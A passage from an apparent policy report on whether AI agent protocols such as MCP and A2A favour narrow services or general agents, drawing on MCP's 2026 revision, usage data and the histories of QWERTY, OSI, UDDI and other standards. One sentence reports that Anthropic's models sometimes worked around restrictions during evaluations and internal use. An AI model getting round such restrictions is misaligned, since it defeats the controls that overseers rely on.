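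Such a program gains fairly little from MCP, however. A programmer who already knows which clause checker to use can connect to its ordinary programming interface. MCP standardises how to request a list of tools, send a call and return a result, but not the inputs and outputs of any particular kind of service. One company's checker may take "text" and "country" and return clause numbers, while a rival's takes "document" and "governing_law" and returns whole paragraphs. A language model can read the rival's description and switch straight away, but the fixed program won't work with the rival's checker until someone rewrites it.

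This weakens the earlier suggestion that a protocol might help simple combinations of services more than it helps agents. The suggestion could be true of a protocol that gave all clause checkers the same inputs and outputs, but with MCP, rival services are interchangeable for a language model and not for a simple program.

A server can also publish a schema for its output, and its structured results must then match it. This helps programs because the format is known in advance. But publishing a schema is optional, and each company writes its own.

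The usual layout also has a model at the centre. Caitie McCaffrey, a Microsoft engineer who helps maintain MCP, describes a typical "single-client, many-server" pattern in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). The translator and the clause checker each respond to the application, and the application's model carries information between them.

### The July 2026 revision

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Before then, client and server opened a session with a handshake, and the server might have to store session data between calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and sessions. Each request now carries all the information the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it.

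A service that needs to remember something now returns an identifier. For example, a shop's server returns a basket number, and the model includes that number when it adds an item. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports in its release announcement that identifiers work better than hidden session data, because the model can see them and pass them from one tool to another.

The change mainly makes servers cheaper to run, and it favours neither narrow services nor general agents by much. A small company can now host its clause checker much like an ordinary website, and a fixed program can copy a basket number as easily as a model can.

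The maintainers also deprecated a feature called Sampling, so it still works but new products shouldn't use it. Sampling lets a server use the customer's language model. A clause checker can ask that model to interpret a difficult sentence, so its maker doesn't need a contract with an AI company. The maintainers now advise makers to connect directly to a model provider. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* points out that this moves the cost to whoever builds the server. A calendar tool doesn't need a language model, but many narrow AI services do, so the change is a small step away from what supporters of composition want. Makers have at least twelve months to adapt.

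Another change, an optional extension called Tasks, lets a server return a receipt for a slow job immediately, so the client can check back later. It suits both an overnight simulation of a drug molecule and a general agent that works for hours.

### Human approval is only a recommendation

In the exchange above, the employee never had to approve the call to the clause checker. The specification recommends approval, stating that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call, and that applications should ask for confirmation. In technical standards, developers may set aside a capitalised SHOULD for a good reason, but not a MUST. The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) had the same wording, so approval has not become compulsory in the two years since.

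An overview that the Model Context Protocol project drafted for the July revision uses stricter but non-binding language. It says that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the same page says that words like "must" are binding only in capitals. The overview also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

That concession is probably correct. A server has access only to the messages it receives, and no required field in a request records whether a person approved the call. Even if one did, the server would have to rely on the application to fill it in honestly.

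The July revision does give servers a standard way to pause and ask for more information. Supabase, a database company, welcomed it in the release announcement because its tools could then ask the user to confirm before creating a paid project or deleting data. The server still depends on the application to put the question to a person.

Optional approval helps general agents more than it helps people who choose services by hand. The chemist already decides on each call, so a compulsory prompt would add almost nothing. But if an agent makes 200 calls in an afternoon and a person needs 15 seconds to check each one, compulsory approval would take 50 minutes and remove much of the reason for using an agent.

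The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) expect people to be present less often. They write in their August 2026 roadmap that authorisation currently assumes "a person approving access in a browser", but that more and more callers are agents acting for a user who "isn't present", or agents passing some of their authority to others. The maintainers plan to give servers a standard way to recognise and trust such agents. Under a draft extension for file transfers, which the project described in November 2026, the user approves each transfer, but the agent's policy decides if no user is present.

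Companies can set stricter limits of their own. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how GitHub runs its MCP server in read-only mode for automated workflows, sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions, and uses a list of approved tools to control what an agent can see. Other companies could copy this design, but MCP doesn't require them to.

### Handing the whole task to another agent

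A2A gives the caller less control over the steps. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) explains that each agent publishes an Agent Card listing its abilities and where to reach it. Another agent reads the card, delegates a task and exchanges messages about it.

With MCP, the firm's assistant would call the clause checker, read the result and then call the scheduler. With A2A, the assistant could ask a law firm's agent to renew the contract on terms no worse than last year's. The law firm's agent would choose its own tools and might pass part of the job to someone else. The assistant would see only the messages and the result.

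This could suit specialists, because a law firm can sell its agent's work without revealing its methods. The agent behind the card might be very narrow, or might mostly pass questions to human lawyers, but the customer can't easily tell. A general agent could publish the same card and do the same job. An MCP tool's input schema limits what a caller can send, whereas a delegated task can be as open-ended as the two agents' makers allow.

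### What the protocols leave out

Kang and Diponegoro scored five agent protocols on their support for six governance functions: group membership, structured deliberation, voting, recording dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. A protocol earned two points for each function it fully supported and one for each it partially supported, for a maximum of 12.

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol and ERC-8004, a proposed registry of agents on the Ethereum blockchain, scored highest, with 2 each. MCP and A2A scored 1, and the Agent Network Protocol scored 0. None of the five supports human escalation, such as a rule that sends a decision to a vice-president when the agents' average confidence falls below 60%. MCP servers can ask the user for information, but Kang and Diponegoro didn't count this because MCP has no rule for when a decision must go to a person.

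The test is demanding, and it is designed for groups of agents that make decisions together. A translation service doesn't need to vote, so the absence of most of the missing functions is weak evidence about whether the protocols favour general agents. Escalation and audit matter more, since anyone supervising a chain of narrow services would want both. Companies can also build these functions on top of a protocol, as Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge.

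The scores predate the July revision. MCP received its one point for partial audit support, which relied partly on sessions that the maintainers have since removed. But the revision documents a common way to trace a request across several systems, so a new assessment could raise or lower MCP's score.

Some of the study's version history also looks unreliable. Kang and Diponegoro refer to "MCP v1.1", but MCP versions are identified by date. They describe A2A as public for "6+ months", while Bucknall and colleagues date its release to April 2025, more than a year before the study. Kang and Diponegoro also report that nobody had written a governance extension for A2A. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because they date the extension mechanism itself to May 2026, about a month before the study.

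### What MCP tools do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) has the best data on how people use MCP. Merlin Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 public tools from 19,388 servers. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. It also sorted the servers by whether they give access to a constrained environment, such as one company's database, or an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole computer. Stein had download counts for 3,854 of the servers.

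| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that read data | 51% | 32% |
| Tools that analyse or plan | 13% | 3% |
| Tools that act, such as by editing a file | 36% | 65% |
| Narrow-purpose tools | 86% | 55% |
| General-purpose tools | 14% | 45% |

Most published tools are narrow, and more of them read information than take actions, much like the world Drexler hoped for. But downloads look more like those of a world of general agents, and the resemblance is growing. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, mostly because of tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer.

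Most of the narrow tools in the table are also not narrow AI services in Drexler's sense. A tool that fetches calendar entries, for example, is ordinary software with no AI in it. The closest match is probably the analysis category, which received only 3% of downloads and includes a server for reasoning through biomedical questions. The match is rough, because the category also includes calculators and scratchpads, and an AI image generator might count as an action tool instead. But judging by these figures, people seem to use MCP mostly to give a general model data and the ability to act, while the model does the reasoning itself.

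A narrow tool can still have serious effects. Stein counted 47 MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Sending cryptocurrency is a very narrow task, but it may be impossible to undo.

Stein's numbers have several weaknesses. Downloads measure installations, not how often agents call a tool, and installing a server counts as a download of every tool on it. The rise in action tools started from a very small base, with monthly downloads growing from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Human experts agreed with the model's classification of tools as narrow or general only 72% of the time.

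The data also mostly reflect what programmers use. Software and IT servers received 90% of downloads, and the counts exclude remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in chat applications. An office worker who uses a translation service through a chat assistant wouldn't be counted, so narrow services might be more popular among ordinary users than the table suggests.

The figures also don't isolate the effect of the protocol. Coding agents became popular over the same months and would have needed ways to edit files and run programs even if MCP hadn't existed. But the data do show that use shifted towards general-purpose action even though a very successful shared protocol had about 150,000 narrow tools.

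### Training general models on the tools

A standard can also affect how developers train models. To teach a model to use tools, they need many tools for it to practise with, and MCP provides a large free supply, described in a common format. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used MCP tools to train Kimi K2, a general model released in July 2025. The model's technical report describes generating training tasks from real MCP tools collected on GitHub and a larger set of synthetic tools.

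So a protocol for connecting tools has already helped at least one company train a general model to be a better agent. The effect may be modest, because developers were training models to use tools before MCP existed and can invent practice tools when they run out of real ones. Still, a company that publishes a narrow tool may also be contributing, without payment, to the training of general agents. Developers could instead use the same tools to train a small model that only matches requests to services, which would fit Drexler's plan much better.

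General agents now also help to write the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. This help makes it easier for specialists to publish services, but also for an agent to write the tool it needs instead of using a specialist's.

### Command lines, browsers and screens

For much of 2026, developers argued about whether agents need MCP. The main alternative is the command line, where programmers control a computer by typing commands. According to Gradient Flow's *What happens when your agent can touch money*, one side wanted agents to run existing command-line programs, and the other wanted a structured way to find services, log in and call them.

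Zechner (2025), a software developer, reported that GitHub's MCP server usually gave much worse results than letting an agent run GitHub's command-line program. Poehnelt, who built a command-line program for Google Workspace mainly for agents, thinks command lines are increasingly the easiest way for agents to reach outside systems.

In the August roadmap, MCP's maintainers acknowledge that a model connected to a server with a hundred tools has to process all their descriptions before the user has asked anything, and that models tend to choose worse as the list grows. This is a problem for anyone who wants to connect a model to thousands of narrow services. The maintainers plan to let servers show a few tools first and reveal more as the conversation becomes more specific.

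Other developers think command lines and MCP suit different situations. Haldar, in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, recommends command lines for personal agents on a machine the user controls, and MCP for companies that want central governance and separate teams for agents and services. Zechner notes that MCP is the only option for applications that can't run commands. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?*, Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who helps maintain MCP, told a developers' conference, "You clearly want both." Most of this is practitioners' opinion, and a systematic comparison could support different conclusions.

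Whether standards can steer the field depends less on which approach wins than on whether agents have a choice. Agents can also operate browsers and ordinary screens, and people often install MCP servers, such as Microsoft's browser-control tool Playwright, to give them that ability.

If a future version of MCP excluded general agents, their developers could move much of the work to the command line or the browser. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use, so an agent might do the same even if its developers hadn't intended it.

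A protocol has more influence in companies that tightly control their software. McLuckie (2026) writes that developers typically connected a dozen MCP servers to their coding agents before the company's platform team could ask questions, and expects the July revision to help those teams regain control. If a bank allows only approved MCP servers and blocks command lines and browsers, the protocol's rules do limit the bank's agents. But most of the restriction comes from the bank's policy, which it could apply without any change to MCP.

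### What small specialists gain

Supporters of composition can reply that shared connectors give specialists more customers, whoever makes the calls. The July release announcement contains some evidence for this. Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, reported that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Figma, a design company, reported that more people were using its MCP server to bring generated work into its design tool.

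Companies featured in a release announcement are happy with the product, so their experience may not be typical. In Honeycomb's case, the new use also comes from agents, which is good for Honeycomb but doesn't give anyone a reason to build fewer agents.

The number of public tools grew from roughly 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, which suggests a small company can enter the market easily. Finding users may be harder. In Stein's data, official servers from registered companies provided about 5% of the tools but received 58% of server downloads (45 million of 78 million). Those companies include Google and Stripe as well as smaller ones, so the figures don't show how small specialists fared. They do suggest that most newcomers share a fairly small part of the market.

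Revenue would be a better measure, because the company that owns the general agent may keep much of the savings from cheaper tools. Researchers could compare the sales of small specialist companies that adopted MCP early with those of similar companies that adopted it late. Unless the early adopters earned noticeably more, it would be hard to argue that the protocol is shifting money towards narrow services.

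### Where MCP is heading

The maintainers plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027. Proposals that fit the roadmap's five priorities get faster review, so the priorities are a reasonable guide to what that version will contain. Two of them are better messaging for long-running agents and identity and security for agents that act without their user. A third is partly about helping models choose among large numbers of tools. The other two, simpler hosting and better software kits for developers, would help every kind of user.

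None of the five would give competing services of the same kind a common set of inputs and outputs, which a fixed program would need to swap one service for another. Companies that build agents are among MCP's heaviest users, and the maintainers are mostly solving the problems those companies report, so this can happen without any hostility to narrow services. The market probably influences the protocol more than the reverse.

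If so, MCP will probably keep making general agents somewhat more useful, while narrow tools multiply around them. That course also gets harder to change as more software depends on the protocol. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A rival protocol designed for narrow services would have to win over many of those developers, most of whom already have something that works.

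## Why some standards win and others fail

A late rival to MCP would need more than a better design, because much of a protocol's value to each user comes from its other users. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, and people in computing have tried several times to do roughly what supporters of narrow services hope to do now.

### How an early lead can decide the outcome

Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models a contest between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the numbers from a simple version of the model, and they are easy to apply to protocols.

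Suppose protocol A suits fixed workflows and protocol B suits general agents. Before anyone has adopted either, hospitals value A at 10 and B at 8, while software firms value A at 8 and B at 10. A protocol's value rises by 0.1 with each adopter. Hospitals and software firms arrive one at a time in random order, pick whichever protocol is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

At first, every hospital picks A and every software firm picks B. But a hospital will pick B once B leads by more than 20 adopters, because 8 + 0.1 × (B's adopters) is then greater than 10 + 0.1 × (A's adopters). If A has 30 adopters and B has 51, for example, a hospital values A at 13 and B at 13.1. From then on, hospitals choose B too, so its lead keeps growing.

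If hospitals and software firms are equally common, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. On average, it takes 441 adopters (21²) for one protocol to get 21 ahead and win. Both protocols start with an even chance, but one that happens to get 10 ahead has a 74% chance of winning (31/42).

Small payments can therefore have a large effect early on but very little later. If a government paid 1 to everyone who adopted A from the start, A's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 74%. Once B led by 1,000, the government would have to pay each new hospital more than 98 to choose A, and each software firm more than 102. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, drew the same lesson about subsidies from an earlier version of the model. MCP already has tens of thousands of servers, so persuading people to adopt a new rival would probably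 require large payments.

In the example, each extra adopter adds the same value, but Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the benefits level off. A hospital may gain a lot from the first few dozen medical services on a protocol and almost nothing from another thousand tools for programmers. If the benefit stopped growing at 100 adopters, a hospital would never value B at more than 18, so it would keep choosing A once A had more than 80 adopters. A protocol for narrow services might therefore survive in medicine or banking without winning the whole market.

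### The dispute over lock-in

Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with an inferior standard. The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), traces the layout to an early typewriter whose inventor rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and companies were introducing rival designs. But touch typing appeared late in that decade, and its teachers used QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, so new typists expected to find QWERTY at work and learned it too.

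David gave three causes of QWERTY's lock-in: the typewriter and the typist's skills had to match, the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not easily relearn. Makers of other typewriters switched to QWERTY because they could do so cheaply. The situation is somewhat similar when AI developers train models on MCP tools, because it may be easier to offer a new service over MCP than to retrain the models.

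David also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard supposedly paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Their Reason article, *Typing Errors* (1996), explains the Navy study's flaws. Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak became 75% faster, compared with 28% for 18 typists who got more practice on QWERTY. But the Navy measured the two groups' starting speeds differently, which cut the QWERTY group's reported improvement by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, apparently ran the experiment.

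A more careful government study in the mid-1950s suggested the opposite. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training on the Dvorak keyboard, at four hours a day, to type as fast as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than a matched group that practised on QWERTY.

Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis were right that switching to Dvorak would not have been worthwhile, but that they never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won. The remaining disagreement about the keyboards' quality is fairly small. Liebowitz and Margolis cite an advantage for Dvorak of at most 2–6%, while Puffert cites an ergonomics expert's estimate of about 10%.

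Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. According to Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose between competing platforms in 60 experimental markets. None of the markets got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a substantial head start. A follow-up, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality. But people in a laboratory have no software to rewrite, and they can see the difference in quality much sooner than a company choosing a protocol can.

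Puffert's best example of a costly lock-in is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. One historian estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, although another defended the small ones. The mines owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the small ones were gone. They were replaced only after the government nationalised both industries. AI protocols also have many independent owners, but changing software is much cheaper than changing wagons and the equipment around them.

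Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that a company with a better product can pay people to switch. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Everyone picks A, although after 90 adoptions A is worth 19 and B would have been worth 31. B's owner could prevent this by paying the first 20 adopters the difference in value, for a total of 63, and charging more later. If A already had 1,000 adopters, this would cost about 18,800.

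A standard benefits from an owner who will pay to promote it, and an open protocol for narrow services might not have one. Anthropic could afford to develop and promote MCP because the protocol makes its models more useful. A small company that sells a clause checker would earn little from a wider market for everyone's services. A charity that promoted the protocol for safety reasons couldn't raise the price later to recover its costs.

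Supporters of a steering protocol also need lock-in to be neither too strong nor too weak. Strong lock-in will protect MCP's lead, while weak lock-in could let a narrow protocol win customers from MCP but lose them again whenever general agents offered something better. Supporters' hope that early adoption would make the pattern last was more plausible in 2024, before the market had a leading protocol.

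### TCP/IP and OSI

Government support can't always make up for a late start. The internet runs on TCP/IP, a pair of protocols that send data between networks and check that it arrives. In the 1980s, many governments expected another set of standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), to connect the world's computers. Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) reports that almost every country's government actively opposed adopting the internet because they regarded it as a non-standard American technology. The European Community, national telephone authorities, and manufacturers including IBM endorsed OSI.

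The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which took over the development of TCP/IP, wanted each proposal to come with a working program, and engineers revised the specification as they tested it. The International Organization for Standardization and its partners, which developed OSI, instead tried to agree on complete specifications before anyone built products.

When OSI's delegates disagreed, they often kept several options. The standard had five classes of transport protocol, for example, partly because telephone companies wanted the network to guarantee delivery while computer makers wanted the computers at each end to do it. Two products could both follow OSI and still fail to communicate. By the early 1990s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, many of the committees writing OSI standards were coordinating by email over TCP/IP.

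The US government supported both sides, however, so this was not a case of the market defeating government. Its defence research agency paid for much of the work on TCP/IP, and on 1 January 1983 it permanently turned off the older protocol on its own network, forcing all users to switch to TCP/IP. The agency also funded a version for the Unix operating system at the University of California, Berkeley, and the openly available code encouraged others to adopt TCP/IP.

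Other parts of the government preferred OSI. In 1988, the Department of Commerce published the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), and from August 1990 federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new network products. But GOSIP didn't require agencies to use OSI. They could also buy TCP/IP, which already connected them to the people and programs they wanted to reach. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

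The 1983 switch was a much easier mandate to carry out. One agency controlled the network, and *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) notes that there were few enough computers for everyone to change on the same day. By the time GOSIP took effect, nobody had that kind of control.

Participants disagree about how much OSI's slow committees contributed to its failure. *The Internet That Wasn't*, by the historian Andrew Russell (2013), recounts the standards' rise and fall. On an internet history mailing list, the network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, called the account pretty accurate but thought it focused too much on the standards process. He considered TCP/IP's head start in users very important, because people get more from a network that lets them reach more people. Dave Crocker, who helped lead the IETF at the time, recalled in *OSI* (2013) that OSI's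 counterpart to the internet's addressing protocol still had a reasonable chance in 1992 of becoming the basis for that protocol's replacement, which suggests that OSI's technology wasn't hopeless.

These explanations fit together, since writing programs early also helps attract users early. A government that backed a standard for narrow services could easily repeat GOSIP's mistake. It could require agencies to buy certified services, but their staff might still use general agents for most of their work.

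### Replacing large programs with small parts

TCP/IP and OSI were two ways to do the same job. A protocol that favours narrow services would also have to change what companies build, as several earlier standards were meant to do.

In the early 1990s, most people did their office work in large programs such as Microsoft Word. Apple designed OpenDoc to replace these with small components. A report could combine one company's text editor with another's table and a third's chart, and the user could buy a better chart component without changing the rest. IBM and the word-processor company WordPerfect joined Apple in promoting it. Apple released OpenDoc for the Macintosh in 1995 and ended development in 1997, when it was losing money and cutting projects.

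The best-supported explanation for OpenDoc's failure is probably that software companies had too little reason to adopt it, though it had other problems, including a heavy demand for memory, and no single explanation is certain. Companies would have had to break their products into cheap parts that customers could easily replace. Microsoft's competing technology, OLE, let them keep their large programs and embed content from one program in another's documents. MCP resembles OLE in that a company can keep its general assistant and add tools to it.

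The next attempt was Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), announced in 2000 by Microsoft, IBM and Ariba, which made purchasing software. Companies would list their online services in a shared directory that software could read. In the most ambitious version of the plan, a manufacturer's program would search the directory for a shipping service, choose one and connect to it without human help. Hundreds of companies supported the project, but its operators closed the public directory in January 2006. Some companies continued to use private UDDI directories for their own services.

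The main reason was probably that businesses didn't want to buy from strangers that a program had found. A manufacturer needs a contract, an agreed price and someone to hold responsible if a shipment disappears. The directory also gave much better information about how to call a service than about whether the service was suitable. Marro and Torr attribute the move to REST, a simpler style of web service, to the complexity of the related technical standards.

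Language models now solve part of UDDI's problem because they can read an ordinary description and judge whether a service is suitable. But this means a general model makes automatic composition practical, and the model doesn't remove the need for a contract.

Companies and researchers founded the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) in 1996 to standardise communication between software agents. Its members included large telecommunications and electronics firms. FIPA gave each message a label such as "request", "propose" or "inform". A travel program could ask several airlines' agents for offers, compare their proposals and accept one. Researchers built free software that followed the standards and used it for many experiments, but few companies used the standards to trade with each other. FIPA became a standards committee of the engineering association IEEE in 2005.

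Weak demand is the most likely reason FIPA's standards failed, because few companies had agents that needed to negotiate with other companies' agents. Researchers also criticised FIPA's definitions, under which an agent could properly "inform" another of a statement only if it believed the statement and intended the other agent to believe it too. Nobody could check this from the messages, so nobody could fully test whether a product followed the standard. A protocol that excluded services with open-ended goals would be hard to test for the same reason, since a service's messages needn't reveal its goals.

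Unix pipes are the most successful attempt to join small programs. Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs had suggested connecting programs like sections of garden hose, and his colleague Ken Thompson added pipes to Unix in the early 1970s. A pipe sends the output of one program into the next. For example, a user can count a firm's suppliers by country by joining three programs that weren't written to handle supplier data: one extracts the country from each record, one sorts the list, and one counts repeated lines.

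Pipes required very little work from developers. Many programs already read and wrote plain text, each was useful by itself, and nobody had to register anything. The programs usually ran on one computer for one user, so UDDI's problems with contracts and trust didn't arise. The user also chose every step, much as Drexler would want.

But pipes didn't stop anyone from building large programs. Unix users also ran databases, web browsers and elaborate text editors. Fifty years later, coding agents write pipelines, so one of the most successful standards for joining small tools helps general agents too.

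### A checklist for two imagined protocols

Thaler and Aboba compared eight cases in a review for the Internet Architecture Board, a senior technical committee of internet engineers. They concluded that a protocol's most important qualities at the start are meeting a real need at a reasonable cost and being useful to early adopters before everyone else has it. Preferably, the benefits should go to whoever does the work.

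Home routers that let several computers share one internet address did well on both counts, because a household could install one without asking anybody. The Wireless Application Protocol, an early attempt to bring the web to mobile phones, did badly because it needed new equipment at the phone company and support in each phone. Developers also faced patent royalties, and companies had to pay $27,000 to take part in maintaining the standard.

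When competing protocols are similarly useful and easy to adopt, free code and open specifications become important. Good technical design matters little at first. Thaler and Aboba judged that IPX, a rival from the software company Novell, was initially better designed than the internet's addressing protocol. IPX lost largely because the internet protocol had free code and fewer restrictions.

Suppose two new AI protocols come out in 2027. The neutral one lets any AI system call any service. The narrow one admits only services that a tester has certified as doing one bounded kind of task, and only people and fixed programs can call those services. Both protocols have free code and a public specification.

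| What helps a protocol succeed | Neutral protocol | Narrow protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater than costs | Likely, but MCP already provides most of the benefits | Mainly for buyers who value certification; service makers must also pay for tests |
| Useful to early adopters | Yes, if a few popular applications support it | Only if a tester is ready and some customers don't need agents |
| Freedom from restrictions | Yes | No, because the restriction is the purpose |
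| Open maintenance | Yes | Yes, but makers of general agents may press for looser rules |
| Room for new uses | Yes | Yes, but new uses could let general agents in |

If 15 of the 20 applications in the earlier market are general agents, the restriction means that an adapter for the narrow protocol reaches only 5 applications. The toolmaker would need a second adapter to reach the other 15, whereas one adapter for the neutral protocol reaches all 20. A toolmaker with time to write only one adapter would almost certainly choose the neutral protocol, unless buyers paid at least four times as much per application for certified tools.

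Some of the review's findings favor the narrow protocol. Thaler and Aboba recommend limiting a protocol's purpose when this makes it simpler and cheaper. They also note that WEP, an early method for securing wireless networks, spread despite its poor design and partly secret encryption method, because users had no alternative and each network could adopt it separately. A protocol for exchanging medical scans between certified services could likewise start in a single hospital, and that hospital would have no alternative if its insurer refused to cover any other kind of AI.

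A narrow protocol that succeeds could then spread beyond its intended use. Thaler and Aboba call a protocol "wildly successful" if people use it far beyond its original purpose or scale. Developers have used HTTP, for example, to get all sorts of traffic past security systems meant to allow only web pages. If a narrow protocol is easy to extend, someone will probably find a way to let a general agent use it. Its designers could make it hard to extend, but then they would struggle to repair its flaws, and Thaler and Aboba consider security flaws combined with limited extensibility a deadly mixture.

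### Adding restrictions later

Supporters could instead let a neutral protocol spread first and add the restriction afterwards. Internet security improvements were adopted slowly even though few people objected to them, which suggests that adding the restriction would also be slow.

| Improvement | Available since | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic | Around 2000 | Widespread, after about two decades |
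| IPv6, which provides many more internet addresses | 1998 | About half of internet users |
| DNSSEC, which authenticates the internet's directory of names | 2005 | Below 10% |

Bucknall and colleagues blame slow adoption on costs and incentives more than on technology. IPv6 isn't compatible with the older version, so early adopters had to pay to run both. With DNSSEC, no organisation gains much until many others have adopted it. A website could protect its visitors with HTTPS even by itself, but certificates were expensive, set-up was difficult, and owners of unencrypted sites lost little by waiting. For years, the main users of HTTPS were sites that handled payments, because the card industry required encryption.

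Cheaper certificates, browser warnings and the US government's order that federal websites use HTTPS eventually overcame these obstacles. The order succeeded where GOSIP had failed. It applied to what agencies ran instead of what they bought, and each agency could comply alone because its visitors' browsers already supported HTTPS.

MCP has already had trouble replacing insecure methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of remote MCP servers that used one method for registering new applications. Of the servers tested, 96.6% had a flaw connected with that method. MCP's maintainers introduced a different approach in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

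In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that an attacker who could change an application's MCP settings might be able to run any command on the user's computer. One proposed solution was to let applications start only verified servers, which would have broken every existing server that runs as a local program. Anthropic replied that the behavior wasn't a vulnerability in MCP and that application developers were responsible for the safeguards.

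MCP is still young enough to change, as its maintainers showed when they removed sessions in July 2026. The developers who had to rewrite their software benefited because the change made servers cheaper to run. A rule against general agents would require similar work from developers but take away many of their customers.

Supporters could try the methods that worked for HTTPS: free tests for narrow services, warnings in AI applications about uncertified ones, and a government order that covers what agencies actually use. The warnings would be the hardest to arrange because many companies that make the leading AI applications also sell general agents, whereas browser makers didn't depend on unencrypted websites for income.

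## Who writes the standards, and what they want

Companies that sell general agents hold most of the board seats at the foundation that houses MCP. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, including someone who wants it to favour narrow services, but everyone with the final say works for one of eight companies. Other standards bodies share power more widely, although large companies are influential in many of them too.

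### Individuals, countries or companies

Standards bodies differ mainly in who can take part. Participants in the IETF, which maintains most internet protocols, act as individuals. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national standards bodies, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, works through governments. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for web pages, and most Linux Foundation funds have companies and other organisations as members.

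| | Who can propose | Who decides | Who can replace the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone | Working groups by rough consensus, then a steering group | Randomly drawn participants |
| ISO | Mainly national standards bodies | National standards bodies, by vote | National standards bodies, at elections |
| ITU | Governments and member companies | Governments, with companies helping on technical work | Governments, at elections |
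| W3C | Anyone can suggest work | Working groups by consensus, after a review by members | Member organisations, at elections |
| MCP | Anyone | Core maintainers, unless a lead maintainer objects | Nobody can remove a lead maintainer |

The IETF has no formal membership and no seats reserved for governments, so anyone can join a working group and submit a draft. The group decides by rough consensus, often gauged by asking people to hum, and its chair must make sure objections get an answer.

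*RFC 8713*, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, describes how a nominating committee chooses candidates for the senior posts. The committee's chair draws ten voting members at random from volunteers who have recently taken part in IETF meetings, with no more than two from the same employer. The chair must announce the source of the random numbers in advance, so anyone can check the draw. The ten pick a candidate for each open post, and another body confirms or rejects the choice. Members of the two main technical bodies usually serve two-year terms.

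Participants can also remove a leader early. If 20 eligible people sign a petition, again with no more than two from any employer, a new randomly drawn committee investigates. Removal requires three-quarters of the votes cast.

Suppose supporters of narrow services made up 10% of a large pool of volunteers. A lottery for the ten seats would give them a 65% chance of at least one seat (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of a majority of six or more. Any small group would be very unlikely to win control this way.

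The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Technology companies pay employees to take part full-time "as individuals", and Bucknall and colleagues report that critics call this corporate capture. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32–42% of the drafts. Critics also complain of a confrontational culture that keeps non-profit organisations out. A charity that wanted a standard for narrow services could join any working group, but it might struggle to pay an engineer to spend several years arguing for one.

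### Eight companies and one shared seat

The Agentic AI Foundation's leadership is much less open. Its governing board controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects, and a technical committee oversees the technical vision. Eight platinum members appoint nearly everyone on both: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, the payments company Block, the financial information company Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

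The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its dues, which are slightly higher for companies that don't already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues for Linux Foundation members | Seats on the board | Seats on the technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One each | One each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One, shared by all gold members | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | None | None |
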